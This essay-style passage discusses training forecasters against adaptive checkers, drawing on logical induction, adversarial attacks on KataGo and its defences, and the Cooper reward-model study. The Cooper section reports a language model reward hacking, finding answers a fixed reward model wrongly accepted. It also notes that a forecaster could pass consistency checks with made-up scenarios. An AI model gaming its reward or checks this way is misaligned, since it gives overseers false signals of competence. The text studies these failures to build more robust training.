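For the algorithm in the paper, the inequalities in the proof limit a trader's profit, but only to 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars for trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars. With a budget of $1, that is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. A strategy that exposes an important contradiction could be much further down the list of traders.

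The algorithm would also take too long to run in practice. It tries one list of prices after another, and for each it calculates the firm's profit under every combination of truth values for the statements the firm trades. Fifty statements have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal". They suggest trying a small set of simple traders in a limited domain, using ordinary optimisation methods to find the prices, but leave open whether this would work well.

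### Go programs that met new attacks

Logical induction recalculates its prices each day, but a neural network has to learn its answers from examples. Experiments with the board game Go show what can happen when such a network trains against an adversary that is also learning.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. The adversary's "cyclic" attack exploits KataGo's errors in evaluating ring-shaped groups of stones. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

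In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against the defended programs. KataGo's defence stopped the original adversary completely, but new ones succeeded. The table shows how often the new adversaries won. More search steps per move make the defended program stronger, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 steps.

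| Defence | New adversary | Search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023 version) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024 version) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
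| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest parallel to a growing checker. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 search steps, each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained against.

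The repairs did not protect KataGo well against similar attacks. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. A human would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them one by one. If forecasters learn in the same way, training on one set of violations may do little to prevent similar ones.

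The experiment also made some KataGo versions look more robust than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively badly against the versions they trained against, but the ninth adversary beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. A search for inconsistent forecasts can get stuck too, so a developer should try a new search method before concluding that few violations remain.

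The defences still helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary almost always lost when the defended KataGo used 4,096 search steps, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of its games against an undefended KataGo at that setting.

A program is easier to defend in Go than in forecasting, for two reasons. The rules of Go decide who has won, so recognising a successful attack requires no verifier. They also limit adversaries to legal moves, whereas a question generator can write any question. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its conditions favour the defender.

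Unlike a Go program, which can avoid losing only by playing well, a forecaster can pass the checks by basing its answers on an imagined scenario. Training against a growing checker might therefore succeed where the Go defences failed and still produce worthless forecasts.

### A reward model that changed during training

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mathematics problems with a judge that also changed during training. The judge was a reward model that compared each answer with a reference answer and estimated whether it was correct.

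Qwen2.5-1.5B trained well with a fixed reward model until about step 120. The reward then jumped to nearly 1, while accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%. The language model had found answers that the reward model wrongly accepted. The language model's final accuracy was 29.7%, down from 54.6% before training.

Cooper updates the reward model at every step. A rule-based program selects an answer that it has marked correct, and an assistant model rewrites that answer to make it wrong. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher. The rule-based program misses more than a third of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, so they are reliable training examples. With these updates, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and final accuracy was 58.1%.

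However, using the rule-based program alone as the reward gave 57.6%, even though that program never changed. A reward can therefore resist exploitation without updates if wrong answers rarely satisfy it. A consistency score is also a fixed formula, but wrong forecasts satisfy it easily. Cooper's method can't fix that for unresolved questions, because its updates need reference answers, which don't exist until the outcomes are known.

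The method might be more useful for the verifier that checks generated tuples. A generator can exploit the verifier's errors much as the language model exploited the fixed reward model. Templates can supply tuples that are certainly valid, and changing a deadline in one makes it invalid. A developer could use such pairs to keep updating the verifier without knowing any outcomes. This would help the search find real violations, but it would not make the forecaster informed.

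### What each side pays

Violations take few queries to find at first. In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini failed between 18% and 66% of tuples, depending on the relation and the source of the questions. The rate was lowest for CONSEQUENCE, which has two questions per tuple, and highest for COND, which has three, so a random search would need about 11 queries per violation for CONSEQUENCE and 5 for COND.

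Finding each violation takes more queries as training makes violations rarer. With three questions per tuple, a random search needs about 300 queries per violation when 1% of tuples fail, and 30,000 when 0.01% do. A search nine times as efficient, the highest ratio reported for the genetic search on chess positions, would still need about 3,300 in the second case. Training on a violation takes about the same effort however rare it was.

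The Go experiments show the same imbalance. Over the nine rounds, attack training took 18 times as much compute as defence training, and Tseng and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck. Faster attack methods would let a developer train against many more attacks.

The comparison is different for someone who needs only one successful attack, such as a bettor. The gift adversary used 6% as much compute as the KataGo version it beat, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5%. These shares are small because the total for KataGo includes all its training, most of which took place before the defence began.

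A growing checker also has to make sure that earlier repairs last. KataGo continued to beat the adversaries from previous rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to keeping games from all of those rounds in the training data. If a consistency checker adds 5,000 tuples per round and retests every old one, it will run 500,000 tests in round 100 and about 25 million in total by then. Retesting a random 5,000 old tuples each round would keep the number of tests per round constant and still reveal widespread forgetting, though it could miss a few lost repairs.

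Other kinds of training can undo the repairs too. When Dragonevskiy trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on facts, the untrained model had the best combined score for accuracy and consistency in two of four runs. A developer therefore has to continue the consistency checks whenever the model trains on something else.

The checker can improve as models do, because a stronger model used as the generator should write fewer invalid tuples and draw on more facts that connect questions. But if the same model is both generator and forecaster, the two share the same gaps. Suppose the model lacks the information that one company has agreed to buy another. Its forecasts for the two companies may conflict, but as a generator it has no basis for comparing them. A generator with different training data, or with access to recent news, would be more likely to find that conflict.

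But a generator doesn't have to be as capable as the forecaster. The original Go adversary loses to amateur players, and Dragonevskiy's learned bettor was a tiny network compared with the language model it bet against. Each became effective by practicing repeatedly against one opponent. Weaker models can therefore serve as generators, but they may need more practice each time the forecaster changes. The separately trained Go adversary took about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of its games against the final KataGo version at 256 search steps.
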